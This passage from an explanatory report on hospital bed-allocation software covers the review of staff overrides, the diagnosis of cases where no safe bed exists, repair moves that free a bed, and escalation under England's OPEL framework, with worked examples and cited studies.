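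When a ward refuses without such a reason, the bed manager needs a way to escalate the dispute. At one American hospital in the review, specialties that declined a patient could direct the emergency department to book general medicine instead. Staff usually did this without escalating the refusal, although the hospital's protocol required them to. A bed log would show this as an ordinary acceptance by a general ward unless the software had kept the first refusal.

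### A log of 200 suggestions

Suppose a hospital reviews a log of 200 suggestions. Bed managers accepted 160 and overrode 40, and every patient ended up in a safe bed. The overrides had four causes:

| Cause | Overrides | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 18 | Repair of the record or connection that produced the error |
| New clinical facts | 12 | An updated request and a new list |
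| Ward refusal | 6 | Discussion with the ward about its reason |
| Preference | 4 | No action yet |

The 18 data errors should be fixed first. Perhaps 11 occurred because the system showed beds as clean too early, and the other 7 came from one outdated equipment register. Fixing those two problems would then remove all 18 errors, cutting overrides from 40 to 22 and raising acceptance from 80% to 89% without changing the ranking.

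Sometimes the record is correct but the software reads the wrong part of it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide risk alert that used diagnoses from a patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. A bed tool with a similar fault might require isolating a patient for an infection that cleared up last year.

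The 12 overrides for new clinical facts may not reflect any fault. If a patient develops diarrhoea at 15:00, a list made at 14:00 could not have allowed for it. Staff should update the patient's needs and ask for a new list, because the bed manager's second choice may also be unsafe. But if the laboratory issued a result two hours before the software received it, the hospital needs a faster connection.

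Shen and Lee found 45 minutes of added waiting per refusal, so the six ward refusals would add about 4.5 hours in total. If five of them came from one ward, its manager may know of a staffing problem that the placement rules don't account for.

The four preferences are too few to justify changing a penalty. They might reflect one person's habit or be the first sign of a poor ranking. The hospital should keep them in the log and see whether a pattern develops.

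The 80% acceptance rate is weak evidence about the quality of the 160 accepted suggestions. A bed manager who approved everything without looking would produce a rate of 100%, however bad the list. Automation bias and time pressure push the rate up. The accepted suggestions probably contain data errors too. If bed managers notice three in four errors, the 18 they caught imply about six that they missed.

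Later events can reveal some bad acceptances. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept a medication alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A bed log could similarly flag patients who are moved within a day of an accepted placement, although some of those moves will have a new clinical cause.

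To find the rest, the hospital has to review accepted suggestions. It could draw 40 of the 160 at random and show an experienced bed manager what was known at the time, without revealing the software's choice. Suppose she finds a clearly better safe bed in six of the 40, or 15%. That suggests about 24 of the 160, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 29%.

### Turning overrides into better rules

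Before its tool went live, Changi held nine review meetings and used the reviewers' disagreements to improve the tool. The reviewers were a team leader, an executive, two senior patient service associates and a senior manager. After each round of corrections, the developer adjusted the scores or the algorithm, ran the tool again and brought the new placements to the next meeting.

Knowing the correct placement helps the developer find the faulty rule, while a bare "Reject" shows only that something was wrong. UCSF held weekly feedback meetings with staff while it introduced its nurse-assignment tool. Oh and colleagues do not describe similar meetings after the launch, but a hospital could continue them and discuss real overrides.

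Before adopting a change to the ranking, the hospital should rerun old cases with it, including those where staff accepted the suggestion. Lowering the penalty for surgical wards, for example, might improve four suggestions that staff overrode but worsen 20 that they accepted.

Software can also learn from overrides automatically, sometimes successfully. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. This increased packing time overall, although some workers had better information and a better solution. The team built an algorithm that anticipated these departures and tested it on randomly assigned orders. On the packages where the team had expected workers to depart, departures fell from 30.1% to 24.5% and packing time fell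 by 4.5%.

Alibaba could test the new instructions by measuring packing time. A bed tool rarely has such a clear measure of success, so a developer may be tempted to train it just to predict what staff will do. If staff repeatedly break a rule, the tool could then learn to recommend breaking it.

For example, suppose that on busy nights staff put 60 of every 100 patients who need isolation into shared bays, with authorisation each time, because no single room is free. If the training records omit the room shortage, the software learns that a shared bay is the usual choice and starts suggesting one for all such patients. If bed managers accept 80% of these suggestions, the next year's records will show 80 shared placements per 100 patients, including some made when a single room was free. Retraining on those records would strengthen the pattern, although nobody had decided to relax the isolation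 rule.

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with donated kidneys in the United States. Hospitals normally receive offers in the order of a ranked waiting list, but the organisations that place kidneys sometimes skip ahead when an organ might otherwise be wasted. Pollack and colleagues excluded donors with recorded out-of-sequence placements so that their models would learn from standard allocation. An AI agent then compared 113 of the learned rules with published research to decide whether to keep each rule, consider the opposite action or ask for more review. This check was exploratory, and the agent chose most of the criteria and literature itself.

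A hospital can remove breaches from its training data only if the log identifies them, and a single "Reject" button does not distinguish them from other overrides. Some breaches will go unrecorded anyway, so the hard constraints should stay outside the part of the software that learns. The software could then propose new penalties for soft constraints, and the owner of each rule could approve or refuse them.

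The software should also wait for enough evidence before proposing anything. Pollack and colleagues let their models recommend an action only when the whole confidence interval lay on one side of a threshold. Suppose a hospital reviews a penalty once staff override more than half of the suggestions that depend on it. If they have overridden 3 of 4, a 99% interval calculated in the same way runs from 22% to 97%, so the software should keep collecting cases. At 30 of 40, the interval runs from 55% to 88%, and the rule's owner should review the penalty.

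## Recognising that no safe bed exists and looking for a way out

By 17:00, the influenza patient from the earlier examples has lost both beds on her suggestion list. Surgical room C has gone to a patient from the operating theatre, and the woman in respiratory room A is not going home today. The only free beds are in shared bay B, where placing her would break the isolation rule, and room D, which has no piped oxygen. The emergency doctor wants her on a ward by 19:00.

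No safe bed exists for a patient when every possible placement within the time she can wait would break at least one hard constraint. Placing her in an occupied bed always breaks one, because two patients cannot share a bed.

### Testing for the condition

A clinician has to set the time limit, because whether a safe bed exists depends on how long the patient can wait. Room A will probably be free at 17:00 tomorrow, which is soon enough if this patient can wait 24 hours but too late if she can wait only two hours.

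The hospital also has to decide how likely a discharge must be before an occupied bed counts as available. At 14:00, room A had an 80% chance of being ready by 17:00. If the hospital requires 90%, one such room is not enough, but two would be, because the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. This assumes the two discharges are independent and neither room goes to another patient first.

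The earlier assignment formula has a solution even when beds run short, because it can leave any patient waiting by setting `y_i` to 1. A patient may be left waiting because no permitted bed exists, or because the plan gives her only safe bed to someone else. The software can tell which by fixing `y_i` at 0 for her and solving again.

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies this test to satellite scheduling. When an operator asks why the schedule leaves out an image, the software forces the image into the schedule. It then reports which rules conflict if no schedule is possible, or which other images would have to be dropped if one is. A bed tool could similarly report that room C is safe for the influenza patient but that the plan gives it to a patient from theatre, an allocation a bed manager might want to dispute.

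### Ruling out a false shortage

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, explain that a planning problem usually has no solution because its rules are too strict or its data are inaccurate. Either can produce an empty suggestion list when a safe bed exists. Before treating a shortage as real, the hospital should check for four mistakes:

| Possible mistake | What the software can look for | Who can confirm |
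|---|---|---|
| Old bed status | Suitable beds whose occupants should have left by now | Ward nurse |
| Bed left out because it needs cleaning | Suitable empty beds that cleaners could finish in time | Cleaning supervisor |
| Expired isolation flag | Flags past their review date | Infection control team |
| Preference coded as hard | Rules whose removal would produce a bed | Owner of the rule |

Out-of-date bed records matter most when the hospital is nearly full. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 beds, one bed in forty suits a particular patient. Suppose 36 beds are empty, but staff have not yet recorded six of the discharges, so the software counts 30. The chance that none of the 30 suits the patient is about 47%, while the chance that none of the 36 does is about 40%. So in about one in seven cases where the software finds no suitable bed, there is one.

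A room that needs cleaning may be ready in time if it moves up the queue. If it is third in line and each clean takes 45 minutes, it will be ready in 2 hours 15 minutes, too late for a patient who can wait only two hours. If the cleaners do it first, it will be ready in 45 minutes.

An expired isolation flag can hide a bed in two ways. If the flag belongs to the waiting patient, the software excludes shared bays that she could use. If it belongs to a patient already in a single room, the software treats that patient as unable to move. Software should not clear a flag just because its review date has passed, since the patient may still be infectious, but it can send the flag to the infection control team to check.

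To find a preference that was coded as a hard constraint, the software can rerun the search with one rule left out at a time. If leaving out a rule makes a bed available, and the hospital's record for that rule lists no harm it prevents, the rule's owner should review it before anyone treats the shortage as real.

The software should not keep loosening rules on its own until it finds a bed. *ORPilot* (2026) describes the same risk in a tool that uses a language model to write planning problems. When a problem has no solution, the tool revises it and tries again. This helps if the tool made a mistake, but makes things worse if the task is impossible. In a hospital, an automatic retry could turn a real shortage into an unsafe suggestion.

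For the influenza patient, the wards confirm that rooms A and C are occupied, and a nurse finds no oxygen outlet in D. Her influenza test is not due until 20:00, an hour after her time limit, so she still needs isolation. The shortage is therefore real, but the infection control team also confirms that the woman in room A no longer needs isolation.

### Finding the rules that conflict

With one patient and four beds, the list of excluded beds already shows why no bed is safe. The software needs a more systematic way to find the reason when a hospital has hundreds of rules, or when rules link several patients.

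A minimal conflicting set is a group of rules that cannot all be met, though any smaller group of them can. Optimisation researchers call it an irreducible infeasible subset. If staff will not move the patient in C, the influenza patient's set has four members:

1. She needs isolation.
2. She needs piped oxygen.
3. She needs a bed by 19:00.
4. The woman in room A stays where she is.

Without the isolation rule, the patient could go to B, and without the oxygen rule, she could go to D. Without the time limit, she could wait for A. If the woman in A could move, staff could put her in B and give A to the influenza patient. (The woman in A still needs piped oxygen, so she could not go to D.)

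A minimal relaxation drops just enough rules to restore a solution. Here, dropping any one of the four rules is enough. *FastDiagP* (2023) formally defines a set of dropped rules as minimal if no smaller part of it would also restore a solution, so two minimal sets can differ in size. The definition also separates requirements that may be dropped from background facts that may not. A hospital should treat "one patient per bed" as a background fact, so that the software never proposes dropping it.

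Khan finds a minimal conflicting set by removing rules one at a time. Suppose the software starts with the four rules above and the rule that men and women cannot share a room. It drops the same-sex rule and solves again, but there is still no bed, so that rule is not part of the cause and stays out. When it then drops the isolation rule, Bay B becomes possible, so that rule goes back in. After five checks, the original four rules remain.

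With 400 rules, this method needs 400 checks. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) describes a faster method that repeatedly divides the rules into groups. If the first 200 rules already conflict with each other, for example, the software can ignore the other 200.

An impossible problem can have an enormous number of conflicts and relaxations, so Junker's method also lets users rank the rules by importance and looks for relaxations that keep the most important ones. If the hospital ranks isolation, oxygen and the time limit above leaving A's occupant where she is, the preferred relaxation is to move her.

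Several patients may have separate conflicts. Suppose a man needs a bed with heart monitoring tonight, and every monitored bed is occupied. Moving the woman in A would not help him. If the software explained only her conflict, staff could move her and then find that the overall plan still failed.

The software could keep its messages short by explaining each patient's shortage separately. In a user study on scheduling meetings, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) found that people strongly preferred shorter explanations.

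### Slack variables in the assignment formula

To find possible changes, the software can add slack variables, which measure how far a plan departs from each rule. The original formula fixed `x_ij` at 0 for every forbidden pair of patient and bed. If patient i has no safe bed, the software can solve a second problem that allows rule violations but counts them. Let `v_ijk` be 1 if putting patient i in bed j would break rule k, and 0 if not.

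| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minimise `Σ_k w_k s_ik + Σ_p r_p m_p` | Find the plan with the smallest total change |
| `Σ_j x_ij = 1` | Patient i must get a bed |
| `Σ_j v_ijk x_ij ≤ s_ik` for every hard constraint k | If her bed breaks rule k, the slack variable `s_ik` must be 1 |
| `x_pb + m_p ≥ 1` for every patient p now in bed b | Patient p stays in bed b or counts as moved |

The weights `w_k` and `r_p` set the penalties for breaking each rule and for moving each patient. Each bed still takes only one patient. Hard constraints still apply to everyone already in a bed, so the software can't solve one patient's problem by breaking a hard constraint for another.

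The software should solve this problem in two separate runs. One run fixes every `s_ik` at 0, so the software can move patients but can't break rules, and it finds the plan that moves A's occupant to B. The other fixes every `m_p` at 0, which allows rule breaches without any transfers, and finds B (no isolation) and D (no oxygen). In a single run, the answer would depend on the weights, and the software could choose a breach over a transfer.

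Chen and colleagues prefer slack variables to deleting rules, because each rule reflects something important and slack shows how much has to change. In one example, a factory problem becomes solvable if one site's capacity rises by at least 50 units. In bed allocation, slack is most useful for rules that involve an amount. An isolation rule is either met or broken, but slack on the time limit would show that the influenza patient must wait 22 hours longer to get room A without a move.

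Suppliers do not have to build these methods from scratch. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can already find sets of conflicting constraints and use penalised slack variables to repair infeasible problems.

Some changes would work in theory, but staff cannot make them. Khan limits the search to changes an operator can make and gives each a cost. The software then applies the lowest-cost change and solves the full problem again to check that it works. A hospital's list might include moving a patient, cleaning a room sooner or opening a closed bed with an extra nurse.

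### What language models can add

A supplier may offer a language model to explain in plain words why the list of beds is empty. The evidence on this comes from other fields, and it favours using the solver to identify the cause.

Chen and colleagues tested language models on 24 planning problems from fields such as manufacturing and transport. When asked how to fix an impossible problem, GPT-4.1 and o3 were each right 89.7% of the time if they could call ready-made solver functions. Without those functions, GPT-4.1 was never right and o3 was right 33.3% of the time.

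A language model may leave out part of a conflict when explaining it, even when given the correct rules. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain sets of conflicting rules found by a solver. It mentioned 64% of the relevant rules in a degree-planning task and 69% in a project-scheduling task. When the prompt also showed how the rules were connected, it mentioned 84% and 85%. With fewer than five rules, the model could give complete explanations without that help, so the influenza patient's conflict should be easy for it to explain.

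Lera-Leri and colleagues also show that a language model can report a conflict that does not exist. They gave one a degree plan and asked why the plan did not place a course in the third semester. The course could have gone there just as well, but the model's answer was that this would break the timing of prerequisites. A bed tool could mislead a bed manager in the same way.

Letting a language model change the rules is riskier still. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on repairing supply-chain problems with planted errors. On average, the models restored a solution in 27.6% of impossible problems. About one in four of the repairs that produced a solution made no operational sense. For example, relaxing a capacity limit can produce a solution in which a site orders ten times what it can physically handle. Two small models trained for this task restored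 a solution in 97.2% of cases.

Newer language models may do better than these, but other kinds of software also give faulty explanations. In Khan's satellite test, a separate explanation layer gave the wrong cause in 29% of cases, while all 15 causes taken directly from the solver were correct. The test was small and covered only one schedule, and Khan works for a company in the field.

Khan's approach also makes the solver's output readable by giving every rule a label that operators understand. In a bed tool, the message templates described earlier could serve the same purpose.

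### Moving another patient to free a bed

In a repair move, staff move one or more patients already in beds to make a safe bed available for another. Here, they would move A's occupant to the free bed in B, clean room A and put the influenza patient there. This uses the same free bed as putting her straight into B, but it keeps her away from the uninfected women.

Suppose it takes 30 minutes to transfer A's occupant, 60 to clean the room and 15 to bring the influenza patient up. If staff start at 17:10, they finish at 18:55, only five minutes before the time limit.

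Much of the burden falls on A's occupant, who loses a single room, has to settle in again and gains nothing from the move. Nurses have to hand over her care, and cleaners have to leave other rooms. The hospital should also check that she is well enough to move and explain the reason to her.

*Integrated patient-to-room and nurse-to-patient assignment in hospital wards* (Brandt, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes transfers as undesirable for patients and nurses, and minimises their number. *BedreFlyt* (Sieve, Schlatte and colleagues, 2025), a proof of concept that plans beds for a Norwegian hospital ward, also minimises transfers. A simple count treats moving a confused patient at 2 a.m. the same as moving a fit one at noon, so it is better to give each patient a separate weight, the `r_p` in the formula.

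Software can search for single moves quickly. It only needs to consider rooms that would be safe for the waiting patient if they were empty, and free beds that would be safe for those rooms' occupants. If 20 rooms would be safe for her and the hospital has five free beds, there are at most 100 single moves to check. Longer chains of moves offer more options but fail more often. If each step has a 90% chance of finishing on time, a three-step chain has a 73% chance of doing so.

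When rules limit who can share a room, moving one patient can free a bed for another. Suppose a ward has ten two-bed rooms. Ten women fill five of them, and eight men are spread over the other five, so that two men each have a room to themselves. The ward has two free beds, but a new woman can't use either because both are in rooms occupied by men. If one of those two men moves in with the other, she can have the empty room.

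Sometimes no rearrangement of patients can make room for a new one. *Combinatorial and Computational Insights about Patient-to-room Assignment under Consideration of Roommate Compatibility* (Brandt, Büsing and Engelhardt, 2025) studies a version of the problem in which each room takes either men or women. Suppose a ward of ten two-bed rooms holds ten men and nine women, so that the only free bed is beside a woman. If another man arrives, the 11 men need six rooms and the nine women need five. The ward is then one room short, so the software can rule out every set of moves within it without searching through them.

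Once the bed manager chooses a repair move, the software has to reserve both beds. Otherwise a colleague could put another patient in B at 17:15, while the patient in A is still packing.

### Three ways to respond to an empty list

Software could silently offer the least bad bed. With the earlier penalties of 25 points for a lack of isolation and 60 for a lack of oxygen, this would be bay B. The argument for this is that the patient has to be somewhere and a busy bed manager gets an immediate answer. Bay B might also be better than a corridor.

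The manager would see B as an ordinary suggestion and, given the evidence on automation bias, might well accept it without noticing that it exposes other patients to influenza. Nobody would look for a repair move, and the hospital's records would not show a shortage. A tool that leaves slack variables switched on in normal use would behave this way even if nobody intended it.

Returning no suggestion avoids proposing a rule breach and is easy to build and test. In Sieve and colleagues' simulations, the software skips any day when no allocation meets every rule and leaves the existing allocation unchanged. Sieve and colleagues acknowledge that a real hospital would need a more refined approach.

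If the screen is blank, the bed manager can't tell whether the hospital has a shortage, the data are wrong or the software has crashed. She has to search by hand at the busiest time, and may never find a move that involves a patient on another ward. She may also take the blank screen as a reason to keep the patient waiting in the emergency department, which carries its own risks.

The software could instead state that no safe bed exists, and show repair moves and labelled breaches separately. At 17:10, the bed manager might see "No safe bed found by 19:00: needs isolation and piped oxygen. Bed status updated at 17:05", followed by two tables:

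| Repair move | Ready | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move A's occupant to B, clean A, then use A | 18:55 | One extra transfer and one urgent clean |

| Option that breaks a rule | Ready | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bed in shared bay B | Now | Isolation |
| Room D | Now | Piped oxygen |
| Wait for A | 17:00 tomorrow at the earliest | Time limit, by 22 hours |

This takes longer to read, and it needs accurate data on patients already in beds as well as the one waiting. If the patient in A still has an old isolation flag, the software will miss the repair move. Regularly showing breaches may also make them seem normal. A hospital could hide them until the bed manager has considered the repair moves, but that would slow her down when a patient is getting worse.

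Stating the shortage openly still seems the best choice for most hospitals, because it makes a safe way out visible and lets managers count how often shortages occur. Unless the hospital has agreed how to compare the harms of the options that break a rule, those options should appear in a neutral order, such as by bed number, because the bed manager may otherwise read the top one as a recommendation.

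The screen also has to update as the repair move progresses. If the cleaners report at 18:15 that room A needs another 45 minutes, the influenza patient can't be in it before 19:15, and the software should immediately show that the move will miss the time limit. Staff then have until 19:00 to agree on another plan.

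## Escalating the decision

At 18:15 the influenza patient's repair move is running late, and she has to be in a safe bed by 19:00. The bed manager has no spare cleaner to send and can't waive the isolation rule or open a closed room. Escalation passes the decision to people who can do these things, and a rule sets when to escalate and to whom.

### Who can do what

Job titles and exact powers depend on local policy, but a typical chain looks like this:

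| Person | What they can do that the people above them in this table cannot |
|---|---|
| Senior nurse or site manager | Move cleaners, porters and nurses between wards, settle a ward's refusal, press for discharges |
| Infection control team | Decide whether a patient still needs isolation, or whether patients with the same infection may share a bay |
| Consultant responsible for the patient | Change her clinical requirements or her time limit |
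| Executive on call | Open closed beds, cancel planned admissions, approve a temporary care space |
| Neighbouring hospital or regional body | Accept a transfer, take some of the ambulances, find places outside hospital for patients who are ready to leave |

English guidance is most specific about the executive's powers. In NHS England's *Appendix F* (2024), which lists actions for hospital trusts, the site team leads the discussion about opening extra space, but postponing some planned surgery and cancer treatment requires direction from the chief operating officer or someone more senior. NHS England's *Principles for providing patient care in corridors* requires executive approval for any use of a temporary care space. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, which plans health services in that part of England, requires executive oversight whenever escalation affects where patients are placed.

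The software should choose whom to ask based on which rules conflict, because the infection control team and the consultant have authority over particular rules but don't outrank the site manager. The influenza patient's conflict involves isolation, oxygen, a time limit and another patient's bed, so the infection control team, the consultant and the site manager could each resolve part of it. If each takes ten minutes to answer, asking them in turn uses 30 of the 45 minutes left, while asking them all at once uses ten. One named person should still be responsible for the case, because three people acting separately could promise the same bed twice.

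### Transfers and ambulance diversion

A transfer sends one patient to another hospital, while diversion sends future ambulances there. Diversion doesn't help a patient already in the emergency department, though it may keep the next single room free for another patient with similar needs. A transfer requires a suitable bed at the receiving hospital, an ambulance with a crew, and a patient well enough to travel, so it is often the slowest option.

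In England a local co-ordination centre arranges this help. At the highest level of pressure, the centre works with the ambulance service to spread arrivals between emergency departments, according to NHS England's *Appendix J* (2024). It can also ask community services to reassess how many patients they can take.

NHS England's *SCC guidance* changed the rules for these centres from the end of March 2026. Under the guidance, an integrated care board can run its own centre, share one across a larger area, pay an outside provider, or give the job to a local health provider. The last option could put a hospital that is short of beds in charge of sharing them out, and NHS England asks for safeguards against such conflicts of interest.

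The new guidance calls for cover from 8am to 6pm every day, with arrangements such as an on-call rota outside those hours. A bed tool therefore needs a contact list that changes with the time of day, because a message sent to the daytime mailbox at 6:15pm might not be read until morning.

### One patient or the whole hospital

Hospitals need one escalation process for a patient who cannot be placed and another for pressure on the whole hospital, because either problem can occur without the other. A fairly quiet hospital can lack a safe bed for a patient who needs something scarce, such as a single room with heart monitoring, while a very full one may still have the right bed for the next patient.

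England measures the second with its Operational Pressures Escalation Levels (OPEL). The current version is NHS England's *Integrated operational pressures escalation levels (OPEL) framework 2024 to 2026* (2024), last updated in May 2025. NHS England's *Winter planning 2026/27* tells integrated care boards to keep using OPEL this winter, although the framework's title only covers 2024 to 2026.

Each hospital with a major emergency department scores ten measures from 0 to 3, using the thresholds in NHS England's *Appendix B* (2024). Here is an invented evening:

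| Measure | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Average ambulance handover | 35 minutes | 2 |
| Emergency patients dealt with inside four hours | 70% | 2 |
| Occupancy of emergency spaces for serious cases | 104% | 3 |
| Median time to treatment | 100 minutes | 1 |
| Emergency patients there for over 12 hours | 7% | 2 |
| Emergency patients referred to a specialty and waiting, as a share of ward beds | 4% | 1 |
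| Bed occupancy | 96% | 2 |
| Beds holding patients who no longer need hospital care | 17% | 2 |
| Discharges in the previous day, as a share of beds | 22% | 1 |
| Beds closed for infection control | 1.5% | 1 |

The total is 17 out of a possible 30. NHS England converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100, and if all ten measures count equally, 17 points becomes 57. That puts the hospital at OPEL 3:

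| Level | Score | Main actions by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| OPEL 1 | 0–15 | Assess pressure by 10:00 each day |
| OPEL 2 | Over 15, up to 40 | Brief the deputy chief operating officer, and review patients who can't reach an assessment unit within an hour of referral |
| OPEL 3 | Over 40, up to 70 | Reassess at least every four hours, discuss opening temporary space where the emergency department is crowded, and consider or prepare a full capacity protocol |
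| OPEL 4 | Over 70 | Reassess every two hours, bring the chief operating officer into flow meetings, start surge plans, and review planned operations |

Six of the ten measures concern the emergency department, and bed occupancy accounts for at most 3 of the 30 points. A hospital with every bed full and no other problem would score 10 out of 100 and stay at OPEL 1. The same hospital would meet a surge threshold based on occupancy alone, like Changi's. A hospital that wants its software to permit surge-only placements must therefore specify which measure triggers them.

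The level can also be based on old data. If a reading is missing, NHS England tells hospitals to resubmit the last known value, because a blank would make the pressure look too low. This is sensible for national reporting, but software that uses the level to permit placements should show how old each reading is.

Hospital managers can leave out an action required at an OPEL level after assessing the risk, provided they report the omission to the local system and the region. They can also start actions early, or keep them in place after the score has fallen. Declaring a critical incident is a separate decision under England's emergency planning rules, so a hospital can spend days at OPEL 4 without declaring one.

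At OPEL 4 the local system can add measures that one hospital could not arrange alone. If a trust starts a "+1 protocol", which puts an extra patient on wards, a director from the local system must set a goal of returning to OPEL 3 within 24 hours. Partners in the system can also review patients with long stays, aiming for 10% more discharges, and suspend patients' choice about where they go next.

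NHS England's *Appendix K* (2024) sets times for further escalation. A local system alerts the region if one of its services has been at OPEL 4 for more than 24 hours, and the region alerts the national team after 48 hours. Those intervals suit a hospital that needs help for a week, but they are too long for the influenza patient, who needs a process that works in minutes.

### Full capacity protocols

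A full capacity protocol moves boarded patients out of a crowded emergency department and spreads them across the wards before beds there are free. Peter Viccellio and colleagues developed it at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, according to *Patients Prefer Boarding in Inpatient Hallways*. In *Full Capacity Protocol*, Lee, Heslin and Viccellio list corridors, conference rooms and supply rooms among the spaces wards may use.

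The term is broader in England. *What happens if trusts can no longer cope*, an older briefing from NHS Providers, the trusts' membership body, lists ambulance diversion and mixed-sex accommodation among the possible measures.

Triggers for escalation vary widely between hospitals. *Determinants of Adoption and Implementation of Full Capacity Protocols in U.S. Hospitals* describes a three-level American protocol that can begin when 85% of emergency department beds are full. An alert then appears on every inpatient computer. A Canadian hospital started moving patients whenever its emergency department was two patients over capacity.

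*The role of full capacity protocols on mitigating overcrowding in EDs* (Villa-Roel, Guo and colleagues, 2012) screened 14,446 records up to 2009 and found only one protocol that had been evaluated by itself, the Canadian one. Admitted patients' average time in the emergency department fell from 18.9 to 13.9 hours, and the number boarding there fell by 37%. The reviewers rated the study as weak. It compared one hospital before and after the change, and had appeared only as two conference abstracts.

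Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem began placing patients in ward corridors in 2016. Ben Shoham and Munter (2021), in *The association between hallway boarding in internal wards, readmission and mortality rates*, analysed 20,545 admissions to two wards there from 2013 to 2019. The average number of patients rose from 40 in each ward to 46 in one and 45 in the other, without extra staff. After adjustment for age, illness and time trends, the odds of dying in hospital were 24% lower under the corridor policy (confidence interval 10% to 35%). Readmissions rose slightly, and deaths within 30 days of discharge did not clearly change.

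It would be surprising if crowding a ward saved lives. Shorter waits in the emergency department could explain the result, as Ben Shoham and Munter suggest, but so could other changes at the hospital over those seven years. The study is better evidence against a large rise in deaths than for a fall. Whether the practice is acceptable also depends on more than deaths. An Israeli government committee recommended banning it because it violates patients' privacy and dignity.

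*An initiative to reduce psychiatric boarding in a Cape Town emergency department* reports a 57% fall in the prevalence of boarding and a 6% rise in readmissions. The hospital strengthened its psychiatric wards at the same time as it started using their corridors, so the fall in boarding can't be attributed entirely to the protocol.

These protocols help least with the patients who are hardest to place. Villa-Roel and colleagues describe an American hospital that sent 2,042 of 55,062 admissions to ward corridors over four years. The hospital excluded anyone who needed isolation or high-flow oxygen. The protocol of Hywel Dda University Health Board in Wales also excludes patients who need isolation. The influenza patient would therefore stay in the emergency department while patients who were easier to place left. She might benefit if a stable patient moved from a single room to a ward corridor,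 but that repair move would put somebody else in a temporary care space.

### How escalation fails

The software should normally finish checking for a false shortage before it contacts anybody, and make contact sooner only when the patient's time limit is very short. Suppose instead that it messages the site manager whenever a suggestion list is empty. This happens 12 times in a shift, and in nine cases the bed manager soon finds an out-of-date bed record or a simple repair move. Because three-quarters of the messages needed no response, the site manager will reasonably start leaving them for ten minutes, including the three that matter. Doctors who override most of their medication alerts have learned the same habit.

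Hospital-wide alarms have the same weakness if the threshold is too low. One of Cheshire and Merseyside's triggers for escalation is having every emergency cubicle occupied. At Massachusetts General Hospital, the emergency department reaches or exceeds its bedded capacity every day, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Using a Full-Capacity Protocol to allow inpatient floor boarding*. That trigger would set off an alarm there every day, so it wouldn't help staff recognize when the department was unusually crowded.

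Escalation also fails when it reaches people who have no beds to give. IBTimes UK's *NHS Winter Crisis Deepens as Flu and COVID Surge* reported that Nottingham University Hospitals declared a critical incident on Monday 23 November 2026, its second of the autumn. Almost 100 patients at its Queen's Medical Centre were waiting for a ward bed, while 208 patients across the trust were well enough to go home but still occupied beds. By Wednesday afternoon the 208 had fallen to about 180, which the trust said was still more than 100 above the level at which patients move smoothly through its hospitals. The declaration may have helped, but it did not quickly free enough beds.

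The trust that runs Royal Derby Hospital declared a critical incident on the same Monday, and Sherwood Forest Hospitals, north of Nottingham, followed on the Wednesday. Influenza tends to fill neighbouring hospitals at the same time, so a plan that ends with "transfer to the next hospital" is likely to fail when managers most need it.

Under NHS England's rules, if a hospital cannot carry out all its OPEL 4 actions, the local system must find out why and pass unresolved obstacles to the region. Software could do the same for one patient by giving each responder an "unable" button that prompts for a reason and passes the case on immediately. Without the button, someone who cannot help might hold the case for half an hour to avoid seeming impolite.

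Hospitals may end up applying surge rules all the time. NHS England says hospitals should care for patients in corridors only in extreme circumstances, but acknowledges in its guidance that some now do so more regularly. Healthcare Management's *'Corridor care' on the rise as hospitals seeks to free up ambulances* reports that BBC Newsnight found at least 36 hospitals using a "Continuous Flow Model", which sends emergency patients to wards even when those wards are full. The chief executive of one of them, in Norwich, argues that freeing ambulances quickly saves lives. She may be right, but a hospital that always works this way has no reserve left for a surge.

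Written limits don't reliably stop this drift. NHS England had told hospitals to avoid putting patients from vulnerable groups in emergency department corridors, but 41 of the 73 trusts from which The BMJ obtained data did so in 2026, according to UA.News' *56% of England’s trusts placed vulnerable patients in corridors*. A contributor to the website of the charity Patient Safety Learning calls the corridor guidance an example of "work as imagined rather than work as done".

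It is also hard to learn nationally which emergency measures work. NHS England does not centrally record all the actions hospitals take beyond the OPEL 4 threshold, according to a health minister's written answer to Parliament (Smyth, 2026, *Hospitals*).

One remedy is to make every surge declaration expire automatically after 24 hours. The software would then stop suggesting surge-only placements unless a named executive renewed the declaration and recorded why.

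### The clock and the message

NHS England's rule for late data is a useful model for escalating a single patient's case. Hospitals must submit their OPEL readings by 10:00. If the readings are late, the local system must escalate the problem by 10:30 and state who is accountable for fixing it, why the readings are late and when the problem will be resolved.

A bed tool could start a similar clock as soon as staff confirm that no safe bed exists. It should count back from the patient's time limit:

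latest time to ask = time limit − time to get an answer − time to carry out the plan

Suppose each request takes ten minutes to answer. If staffing a closed room and moving the patient there takes 90 minutes, somebody has to request it by 17:20 to meet a 19:00 limit. If a transfer takes three hours, somebody has to request it by 15:50, 70 minutes before the influenza patient lost her last safe bed. A tool that tries one level at a time, with a fixed wait at each, will often reach the slow options too late. It is better to warn the people who control those options while quicker plans are still under way, even though some warnings will prove unnecessary.

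The message has to let a busy person decide without opening another screen. At 18:15, the site manager might receive this:

"A patient in the emergency department needs isolation (suspected influenza) and piped oxygen by 19:00. Room A is suitable, but cleaning will make it 15 minutes late. Bay B is full and has no isolation. Room D has no piped oxygen. Can you send a second cleaner to Room A? If you don't reply by 18:20, this goes to the senior nurse on duty."

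The escalation message gives the patient's needs, the options tried, the rule each one breaks and a specific request. The patient's name can stay in the secure record that the message links to.

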